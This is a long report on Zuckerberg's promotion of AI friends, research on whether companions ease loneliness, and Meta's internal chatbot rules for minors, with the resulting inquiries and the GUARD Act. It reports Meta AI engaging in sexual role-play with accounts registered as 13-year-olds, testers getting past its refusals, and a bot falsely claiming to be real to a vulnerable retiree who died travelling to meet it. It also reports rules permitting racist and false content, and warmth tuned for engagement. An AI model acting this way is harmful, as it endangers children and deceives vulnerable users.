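# Mark Zuckerberg in 2025: AI friends, AI engineers and Meta's chatbot rules for minors

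## Zuckerberg's case for AI friends

Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook in 2004 and is chairman and chief executive of its parent company, Meta, which also owns Instagram and WhatsApp. He owns a minority of Meta's shares, but nearly all of his carry ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes and means other shareholders cannot overrule him. His views on what chatbots are for therefore matter more than a chief executive's usually would.

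Meta offers two kinds of chatbot. Meta AI is its general assistant, built into the three apps and, since April 2025, available as a separate app. AI characters are chatbots with a persona, such as a coach or a girlfriend, and users make many of them with a tool called AI Studio. Users aged 13 to 17 could talk to Meta AI in 2025, but AI Studio was closed to minors by early May, according to 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* (2025). Either kind can serve as an AI companion, a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, emotional support or romance rather than for a task.

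In January 2025 Zuckerberg predicted that AI would soon do the work of a mid-level software engineer. On 26 April the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with minors. Three days later, an interview came out in which he argued for AI friends, and he discussed the idea again in May at a conference of the payments company Stripe. In August Reuters published details of Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say, including to children.

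### The argument in the Patel interview

About eight minutes of Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) concern relationships with AI. Patel, a podcaster who mostly interviews AI researchers and executives, assumed that people already had chatbots as friends and therapists, "maybe more", and that these attachments would deepen as the models became funnier and more personable. He asked how anyone could make sure these attachments were healthy.

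Zuckerberg began by arguing that many questions about whether a use of AI is good can't be answered until people's behaviour becomes visible, and that deciding beforehand that a use is bad "often cuts off value". He based this on a rule he applies to product design, that people are smart and know what is valuable in their lives. When a designer disapproves of something users value, he said, "most of the time in my experience, they're right and you're wrong."

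Zuckerberg's first example was modest: people ask Meta AI how to raise a problem with a girlfriend or have a hard conversation with a boss. He then moved from using a chatbot to help with human relationships to having one as a friend, without remarking on the change. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and "demand for meaningfully more", something like 15. He said AI would "probably not" replace in-person ties, because physical connection is better when people can have it, but many cannot get as much as they want. He expected the stigma around AI companions to fade as society found the words to explain why their users were acting rationally. He said weak "embodiment" was holding the products back for now, as they often showed only a still image of the therapist or girlfriend. Meta was working on lifelike avatars that would gesture and allow an always-on video chat.

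A shortage of friends shows there is a need, but not that a chatbot meets it. For that, Zuckerberg relied on his trust in users, reasoning that if they keep choosing to use something, it is probably doing them good.

Patel challenged this step. He called himself "pretty libertarian" on the subject, but doubted that people on TikTok would say they were happy with the hours they spent there. Meta's staff had shown him prototype glasses with short videos scrolling past at the edge of his vision over breakfast, and he imagined an AI girlfriend on the other side. He feared that Meta was removing all the friction that keeps people from "getting totally reward-hacked by our technology". In machine learning, a system hacks its reward when it scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what the measure stood for. Patel applied the term to people. Attention and approval feel good partly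 because they usually come with having friends, and a product that supplies only the feeling might bring someone back every day to something they would not choose on reflection.

Zuckerberg replied that "people have a good sense of what they want", that the breakfast scene was only a demonstration of multitasking, and that good glasses should be unobtrusive. He then described holographic card games. Most of his reply concerned visual clutter, which is a real design problem but not the one Patel had raised. Only the claim about people's good sense addressed the objection, and Patel had just disputed that claim. Earlier in the interview, Zuckerberg had explained that Meta steers its models by the value users report and by their "revealed preferences", meaning what they do as opposed to what they say, and a person in the state Patel described would score very well on the second measure.

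The case against paternalism still has some merit, since outsiders are poor judges of what consoles a stranger and many new habits look odd at first. But the rule that users know best is most persuasive for adults who can compare a product with the alternatives. It is much less persuasive for a 14-year-old, or for a product that its maker keeps adjusting to the user's responses. Zuckerberg described something close to such a product at the Stripe event. Sydney Lake's *Mark Zuckerberg's dream for AI chatbots to become your friend* (2025) quotes him as saying that people would want a system that "understands them in the way that their feed algorithms do". Feed algorithms, including TikTok's, which Patel used as his example, learn what holds a person's attention.

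### The reaction, and the figures of three and 15

The passage about friends went viral within a day, mostly as a joke. SFist's *Mark Zuckerberg Gets Roasted* (2025) accused him of making up the numbers. In a widely shared parody by Paul Fairie, the average American has three eggs but has demand for 15, so a businessman offers 12 photographs of eggs.

404 Media pointed out that Zuckerberg had spoken of "a handful of companies" making virtual therapists and girlfriends as though Meta were not one of them, even though its AI Studio was full of user-made therapists, some of which falsely claimed to hold licences. Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Television* (2025) contrasted his concern for friendship with a chart Meta had shown in court that April. Over two years, the share of time users spent on friends' posts had fallen from 22% to 17% on Facebook and from 11% to 7% on Instagram. Justin McLeod,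 who ran the dating app Hinge, compared AI friends to junk food, pleasant in the moment and draining over time, and predicted that they would displace human relationships. McLeod has a commercial interest in the question, because a dating app is a rival way to find company. When Lake asked Meta to respond, a spokesperson referred her to the Patel interview, including the part about rehearsing difficult conversations, which is the easiest use to defend and not one McLeod had criticised.

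Zuckerberg gave no source for his figures beyond long experience in social media. Pixel Envy matched "fewer than three" to a survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reported in Daniel Cox's *The State of American Friendship* (2021). Cox's team asked 2,019 adults in May 2021 how many *close* friends they had. Twelve per cent had none, 49% had three or fewer (including those with none), 36% had four to nine, and 13% had ten or more. The median was therefore on the border between three and four. The mean was higher, since it would be slightly more than three even if everyone had the fewest friends their bracket allowed. Pew Research Center's *What does friendship look like in America?* (2023) reports similar results for 5,057 adults, of whom 8% had no close friends, 53% had one to four and 38% had five or more.

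Zuckerberg's figure was a little low even for close friends, and he left out the word "close". The omission matters because 69% of Cox's respondents also had friends they saw only in certain places, such as work or the gym, and 51% had friends they shared an activity with.

The 15 is on much weaker ground. Neither survey asked people how many friends they would like. Pixel Envy's best guess was the work of the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, whose theory, as Scientific American summarises it, sorts a typical person's relationships into layers: around five intimates, then 15 people who count as close, 50 looser friendships and some 150 acquaintances. Researchers dispute the numbers, and in any case they describe how many relationships a person can keep up. A limit on capacity is not a demand. (404 Media found a different candidate for the first figure, a 2024 survey of men for the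 therapy company Talkspace, but it gave three close friends on top of five general ones.)

The general premise that many people want more company than they have holds up better than the statistics. Only 51% of Cox's respondents were very or completely satisfied with the number of friends they had, and satisfaction rose steadily from 29% among people with no close friends to 75% among those with ten or more. In 1990, only 27% of Americans had reported three or fewer close friends. Josh Marcus, in *Mark Zuckerberg says don't worry about loneliness epidemic* (2025), cited a Gallup poll in which 20% of US adults reported daily loneliness. But only about 17% of Cox's respondents were dissatisfied with their number of friends, far fewer than one would expect if the average person were 12 friends short.

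### Whether AI companions reduce loneliness

AI companions seem to reduce loneliness in the first few minutes of use. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), had people spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with a human stranger, on YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 after the stranger. It did not change significantly after YouTube, and it rose among people who did nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot condition, but a later experiment with 1,381 participants had similar results. In that experiment, a caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant built on the same model lowered it by 2.1. The researchers traced most of the difference to whether people felt heard.

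They also ran a week-long version, with less encouraging results than the paper's title suggests. The 314 people who finished seven daily chats felt about six points less lonely after each session than before it. Their loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but so did that of 362 people who only filled in a daily survey, so there is little sign that the relief from each session accumulated.

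Trials that ran for several weeks have mostly found no benefit. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first large ones, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text or by one of two voices, on personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. On average, participants ended slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used the chatbot, so either change could have come from holidays or the season, as the researchers warned. The groups can still be compared with one another, and people assigned personal conversations, the nearest thing to companionship, ended slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked.

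Later trials added the missing comparison. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. They found no overall difference in loneliness or social health between the two groups. In a two-week trial described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-year university students chatted with a supportive bot named Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' mood, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot doesn't let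 them give it.

The largest test is a French trial, reported in Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). They asked half of a sample of adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The sample numbered 12,365, according to Mia Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), which cites the trial against Zuckerberg's argument. Those who talked to AI rated the conversations as pleasant, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family.

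This is strong evidence about people who take up the habit because a researcher asks them to, but weaker evidence about those Zuckerberg was talking about, who go looking for a companion. Elizabeth Dunn, the student trial's senior author, said that students are surrounded by potential friends and that a chatbot might do more for isolated people such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked with a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The chatbot may not have caused that improvement, since the survey-only group in De Freitas's week-long experiment also reported less loneliness without using one.

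For people who chose companions themselves, the evidence is observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using it intensely or for companionship had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who spent longer with the chatbot each day were also lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But the trial did not assign how long they used it, and lonely people may simply talk longer. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four countries, suggests that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and that doing so may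 then make them lonelier, as Vladimir Hedrih reported in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026).

Zuckerberg's claim that AI would "probably not" replace contact in person now looks doubtful. The most recent evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group saw more people in person and became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, even though participants had barely used AI for company and about 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some asked friends and colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. General well-being did not change.

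Patel's worry about reward hacking has also been tested fairly directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activity of one of Meta's own models, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer or colder by set amounts. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than those that avoided one. By the twentieth session the gap was four points. The warm versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, and this difference widened over the month even as the sense of being understood declined. People came to enjoy the conversations less but want them more, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.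 The researchers concluded that the short-term preferences developers typically use to train models overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

The effects were a few points on a long scale, and other trials found little sign of compulsive use. The students who had talked to Sam were less likely to continue afterwards than those who had texted a person. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Guingrich and Graziano found the word games more habit-forming than Replika when they followed up with participants four weeks after their trial.

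## What Meta's chatbots were allowed to say to minors

When Zuckerberg told Patel that designers should trust their users, people inside Meta had been arguing for more than a year about what its chatbots should say to teenagers. Most public information about this argument comes from employees who spoke anonymously for The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), and from emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained by suing the company.

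### Loosening the guardrails

Meta sells advertising on apps open to teenagers, and the guardrails on its first chatbots (the rules, training and filters that limit what a chatbot will say) kept racy conversation to a minimum, while start-ups were selling companions with few limits. According to the Journal's sources, this changed after the 2023 meeting of Defcon, a hacker conference, where contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was much harder to manipulate than its rivals', but it was also duller. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious, and the team loosened the limits. It kept the ban on explicit content but made an exception for romantic role-play, in which the chatbot acts as the user's romantic partner.

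Meta went ahead with the exemption despite staff warnings that it would give adults access to sexualised characters posing as minors, and give minors access to bots that took part in sexual fantasies.

The New Mexico records begin in January 2024. Torrez had sued Meta the month before over social media feeds and child predators, and chatbots became part of the case late. At a hearing on 7 November 2025, he won the inclusion of chatbot records over Meta's objection that producing them so close to trial was "entirely infeasible", as Axios reported in *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes a filing that quoted internal emails and messages and became public on 26 January 2026.

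Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that creating and marketing under-18 romantic characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them, because "it sexualizes minors". In an email, Nick Clegg, who ran global policy until early 2025, called Meta's approach to sexualised companions unwise. He worried that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use for them, and asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for".

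The records give Zuckerberg's view only at second hand. In a message from February 2024, an employee whose name is redacted reported that he wanted companions blocked from "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teens, and did not want adults to have romances with under-18 characters. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, however, he thought Meta should frame the matter around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", be "less restrictive than proposed", and let adults have "racier conversation" about sex.

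The two accounts are compatible, since someone can oppose explicit talk with 14-year-olds and still want fewer limits on nearly everything else. But the phrase "at least younger teens" leaves unclear what a 16-year-old may do, and a ban on explicit talk does not cover romantic talk, which Meta's written rules turned out to permit even with children.

By March 2024 the argument had moved to parental controls. Two employees wrote to each other that Zuckerberg had rejected the controls, and that colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" and that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision".

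The Journal reported the rest of the sequence. Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companion characters to older teens. Safety staff could not get romance removed altogether, so they lobbied to stop characters from impersonating minors and to keep minors away from any bot capable of sexual role-play. In autumn 2024 Zuckerberg was still pushing for fewer restrictions. He asked managers why the bots could not draw on a user's profile, send the first message or join a video call, and why their guardrails had to be so strict. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," employees recalled him saying. Late that year, after safety staff enlisted more senior executives, he approved barring teen accounts from user-made characters. The Journal cites employees and documents from the time for this. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

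The ban did not cover Meta AI, which could also engage in sexual role-play and remained open to everyone aged 13 and over.

### The Journal's test

The Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI and user-made characters over several months, starting in January 2025. It used accounts of different ages, including Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta AI took part in sexual scenarios with those 13-year-olds' accounts, even when the tester began by giving an age and a school grade, and it routinely worked the user's youth into the story. It often refused or changed the subject, but the testers could regularly get past this.

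Meta AI also engaged in sexual role-play when using celebrity voices. Meta had paid up to seven figures to use the voices of actors including Kristen Bell, Judi Dench and John Cena and, according to people familiar with the deals, had promised to keep those voices out of sexually explicit conversations. In Cena's voice, Meta AI began a graphic scenario with a user who had identified herself as a 14-year-old girl. In another chat, it narrated a scene in which Cena was arrested for statutory rape, so the model could evidently describe such conduct as a crime and still act it out. Disney, whose film character Bell had voiced, said it had demanded that Meta stop misusing its characters.

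The newspaper also reviewed user-made characters that Meta had approved and was recommending as popular. The vast majority would enter sexual scenarios with adults, and some presented themselves as children. In February the newspaper sent Meta transcripts from one character with a schoolgirl persona. The character was still available two months later.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said the use described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* that the company did not deny what the bots had done.

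The objection has some force. Testers who try to make a product fail learn what it can do, not how often an ordinary teenager will encounter it, and the Journal didn't estimate that. But Meta's staff had found the same problem. One employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even if the user claimed to be 13. People who worked on the characters also said that users mainly wanted companionship from them, often with romantic overtones, despite repeated attempts to interest users in holiday planning and history homework. If so, a 13-year-old trying to flirt with a chatbot is not very unusual.

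Before the article appeared on 26 April, Meta gave teen accounts a separate version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing, and it sharply reduced explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Some characters that had claimed to be under 18 began calling themselves "ageless", though not consistently. Adults could still engage in romantic role-play, including with characters that described themselves as high-school age. In the last days before publication, Meta AI still often allowed romantic role-play when a user said they were underage. The teen version depended on the age given at registration, so a child who had signed up as an adult would not have received it.

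### The content risk standards

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which showed that Meta's rules had allowed some of the behaviour described in these findings. The document was more than 200 pages long and set out which outputs staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report.

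The standards used examples to show what was allowed. An entry might give a prompt, a sample answer marked acceptable or unacceptable, and the reason for the marking. Jeff Horwitz, who wrote the report, explained in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) that an acceptable answer only had to be tolerable enough that nobody would adjust the model because of it. The document stated that such answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

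These rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The acceptable sample lines for role-play with a minor included descriptions of physical intimacy. Another entry listed as acceptable an answer that admired an eight-year-old user's body, on the grounds that a bot may describe a child in terms that show the child is attractive. The rules did prohibit describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

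It is hard to see how a contractor could consistently distinguish "attractive" from "desirable", or how a model could learn to. The age in the rule is also odd, because the one firm prohibition that Reuters quoted protected children under 13, who were officially too young to use Meta's chatbots. The published extracts contain no matching prohibition for users aged 13 to 17.

Other sections also followed a general ban with an exception or a permissive example. The standards prohibited hate speech but let Meta AI write statements demeaning people for protected characteristics, such as a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The bots could produce falsehoods about real people if they added a disclaimer; the example was an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection. They could not give definitive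 medical advice but could say that advanced colon cancer is typically treated with healing crystals, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Images could show adults, "even the elderly", being punched or kicked, but not death or gore.

Meta's guidelines were strict about some requests. They required the image generator to refuse requests for a naked Taylor Swift, and suggested answering one request for a topless picture with an image of her holding an enormous fish. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow some of the other material, and distinguished between letting users post troubling content and producing it oneself. Because Meta produced this content, it is much harder for the company to use a social network's usual defence that it only hosts what others say.

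Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples concerning children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that a Meta representative also told Engadget the passages were hypotheticals, not actual policy.

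Neither explanation is very convincing. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Horwitz described it to Hendrix as an operational text that Meta was using to train its model, where hypotheticals would be out of place. Permission for romance with minors is also what one would expect after the exemption of 2023 and the work on romance chatbots for under-18s in 2024. Meta's better argument is that its senior policy people never meant to authorise such conversations. That is possible, since they could have approved a 200-page manual without reading every example. Senator Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* (2025) asked Zuckerberg that September how examples got into the document and who approved them.

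Stone said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to share the new version. The provisions on false information and on romantic role-play with adults remained in place. The version Reuters saw also did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users in person.

That omission bears on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, which *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reported the same day. Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who lived in New Jersey, had never fully recovered his mental focus after a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. On Facebook Messenger he began messaging "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta had made and first promoted as a supportive older sister. The bot turned the conversation romantic, told him repeatedly that it was real and gave him an address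 in New York. On 25 March 2025 he set off in the dark to catch a train there, fell, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

The transcript is only about a thousand words long. It opened with a warning that messages came from AI and might be inaccurate, but the bot's first few messages pushed this off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the character's name, beside a blue tick like the one Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that bots seem even more human when they are placed in an inbox people regard as personal. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its bots could say they were real. Four months after the death, Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter. Wongbandue was an adult, so the passages Meta removed from the standards that August would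 not have changed what the bot could say to him.

### Zuckerberg's part in the rules

The content risk standards are the most damaging document in this story, but little evidence connects Zuckerberg to them. Reuters did not name him among the approvers, and its account of the New Mexico filing does not show that he approved or read them. The evidence about him concerns the product's general direction and who could use it.

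Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing, as Reuters acknowledged. Stone accused New Mexico of cherry-picking and complained publicly that the story contradicted its own headline because, according to one of the documents, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with young people. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) quotes the exchange. It also includes a caution from a reader with long experience of a large company that managers who report the chief executive's decision may be inventing it to win an argument. This caution applies especially to the "Mark decision" message, which is one employee's account of what the generative AI leaders said Zuckerberg had decided.

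Stone's point about the headline is weaker than it looks, because Zuckerberg could oppose explicit chats with younger teens and still refuse parental controls. The filing attributes both positions to him. When Engadget asked about the controls, Meta did not address whether he had turned them down in 2024. It replied that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs, that it had announced further tools in October 2025, and that it had just paused teenagers' access to AI characters until those tools were ready.

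Stone said the documents clearly showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs should not be available to younger users. If Zuckerberg gave that direction in February 2024, the company had not carried it out by January 2025, when Meta AI was holding sexual conversations with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Adults could also still have romances with school-age characters. The records do not show whether Zuckerberg was ignored, was misreported, or cared less about this instruction than about the ones to move faster.

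The evidence for those other instructions is better. The complaint after Defcon, the February meeting summary, the veto of an age limit and the remarks of autumn 2024 all suggest that Zuckerberg wanted looser restrictions. Two people who had worked on the chatbots also told Horwitz that Zuckerberg scolded managers in 2024 for excessive caution and was displeased that safety restrictions had made the bots boring. Meta had no comment on that. These accounts are less independent than they appear, because Horwitz worked on both the Wall Street Journal and the Reuters investigations and may have relied on some of the same people. The meeting summary is separate evidence, since New Mexico obtained it through the courts.

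The "choice and non-censorship" reasoning in the meeting summary closely resembles Zuckerberg's own explanation for lifting a ban on Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. In a deposition that the New Mexico jury watched, he said he cared about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves" and had felt constant pressure to "censor our services", according to Newswav's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg tells trial that he resisted censoring platforms*. He had not found the anecdotal examples of harm convincing.

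The trial did little to clarify Zuckerberg's role in the chatbot rules. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta over what the company had told the public about its platforms. The judge's later ruling, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), includes a two-sentence finding on sexualised use of the chatbots. The finding relies on the testimony of Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, and mentions neither Zuckerberg nor the content risk standards.

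The late-2024 decision to bar teen accounts from user-made characters may be the most telling evidence about Zuckerberg's role. It shows that decisions about which chatbots teenagers could use went up to him for approval, and that he could be persuaded to accept a limit, though safety staff needed a long campaign and the help of other executives to persuade him.

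## How Congress, regulators, courts and Meta responded

### Hawley's inquiry and Markey's letter

Republican Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee called for a congressional investigation of Meta on 14 August 2025, the day Reuters published extracts from the content risk standards. The next day Hawley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, wrote to Zuckerberg that the subcommittee would examine whether Meta's AI products enabled the exploitation or deception of children, and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every draft and final version of the standards, a list of the products they governed, safety and incident reports, and the names of those who had changed the policy.

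Dated drafts with names attached could show who wrote the examples about children and whether anyone senior read them. The press reports and the New Mexico filing do not establish either point. Meta missed the deadline, but told Business Insider later that month that it had fixed a technical problem and delivered a first batch of documents. The documents do not seem to have become public, and the inquiry appears to have produced no published findings.

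Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted Meta to bar minors from its chatbots altogether until it could show they were safe. He had asked for the same thing in September 2023, warning that Meta was "rushing out a product prematurely". In his letter of 8 September 2025, Markey complained that the company had disregarded that request and ignored his question about whether it had studied chatbots' social and emotional effects on young users. He concluded that Meta was either hiding such research or not doing it.

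Meta had confirmed to Markey in 2023 that it trained its AI on teenagers' conversations as well as adults'. Markey contrasted this with Zuckerberg's remark on a podcast in spring 2025 that everyone without a human therapist would have an AI one. Markey wrote that no legitimate therapist would use what patients say in that way. He asked Meta to provide a copy of the standards, commit to stop training on minors' chats, and reply by 29 September.

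Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots on 16 September. Matthew Raine testified about his son Adam, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia testified about her son Sewell Setzer, who died at 14 after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI. A third parent, testifying anonymously, described her son's self-harm after he used Character.AI. None of the three cases involved Meta, so the hearing moved attention from Meta's rules to companion chatbots in general. The bill Hawley introduced the following month covers the whole industry.

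### The GUARD Act

The bill's full name is the Guidelines for User Age Verification and Responsible Dialogue Act. Hawley's first cosponsors included the Democrats Richard Blumenthal and Chris Murphy and the Republican Katie Britt, according to his office in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for companies to let minors use companions that solicit or produce sexual content. It would also require chatbots to disclose to users of every age that they are not human and have no professional credentials, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

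To enforce the ban, companies would have to verify ages with something stronger than a birth date the user types in. That would close a gap in Meta's safeguards, which relied on the age given at registration. The original text set fines of up to $100,000 per offence, and the revised bill raises the penalties sharply.

Most of the dispute is about what counts as an AI companion. The bill's first version covered any chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that this would easily cover general tools such as ChatGPT, and that the bill's separate definition of a chatbot could extend to Google's search summaries.

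The Judiciary Committee then narrowed the text. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* argues that the new definition of a companion is still too broad. A system qualifies if it meets either of two tests. The first depends on what the user does, so an assistant becomes a companion once a teenager types that she had a bad day. The second covers systems that present a consistent character, which nearly every assistant with a name does, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. EFF welcomed the change for search engines but thought a customer-service bot trained to respond kindly to frustrated callers might still qualify.

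Meta's record still supports a broad definition. The Wall Street Journal's tests found problems with Meta AI as well as the characters, and a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered a general assistant. But a broad definition could also take away a tool that a 17-year-old uses mainly for schoolwork. Banning romantic or sexual conversation between any chatbot and a minor would address what went wrong at Meta more directly than banning a category of product.

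Supporters of the bill think minors need more than a rule about content. Representative Foushee's office (2026) cited a report suggesting that adolescents may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding, and may not notice that a chatbot's advice is meant to persuade. They are likely to place the most trust in characters that present themselves as friends or mentors. In *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, published by Senator Hawley's office, Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organisation, said that bots mimicking affection leave children vulnerable to predators "on and offline". The committee was also concerned about how slowly Congress had acted on social media. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said AI was developing faster and left "even less time", according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary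 tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

The privacy objection is that a company can't identify minors without checking everyone. EFF's *Tell Congress*, a campaign page against the bill, warns that companies would have to collect sensitive identity data, that people would speak less freely, and that adults unable to prove their age would lose access. It adds that the burden would favour the largest firms over small developers. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans are failed ideas carried over from social media. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills that could leave companies facing different rules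 in different states.

These objections are stronger against the age checks than against the bill's other parts. A chatbot can tell users that it is a machine without checking their identification. Meta's safety staff asked for parental controls in 2024 without success, so relying on companies to offer them voluntarily has worked poorly in this case.

An age limit also does not protect vulnerable adults such as Thongbue Wongbandue. The disclosure rule is the only provision of the bill that might have helped him, and perhaps not much, because his chat already carried an AI label. The rule on credentials would more clearly affect AI Studio chatbots presented as licensed therapists.

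The committee approved the revised bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version the same day, according to Representative Moore's office (2026). Since then the bill has had competition. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that another Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots in August. It also reports that these conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators had called "toothless". By early December 2026 there was no sign of a full Senate vote on the GUARD Act. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to start again.

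### The attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

State officials acted before Congress did. On 27 May 2025, a month after the Wall Street Journal's report, 28 Republican attorneys general sent Meta's chief legal officer a letter with six yes-or-no questions (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). The questions included whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play, whether users under 18 could still access it, whether characters posing as minors still offered it, and whether Meta intended to stop either. The officials gave Meta two weeks to answer.

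They also pointed out that Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" without mentioning companionship or romantic role-play. This was a promising argument for a state because consumer protection law lets attorneys general sue over misleading statements without proving that the product was illegal. New Mexico later won its jury verdict on that kind of claim, although its case was about social media.

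A bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies on 25 August, after the Reuters report. The Illinois Attorney General, who helped lead the group, describes the letter as a call to keep chatbots from having sexually inappropriate conversations with children. The attorneys general argued that conduct that would be unlawful for a person is not excused because a machine does it.

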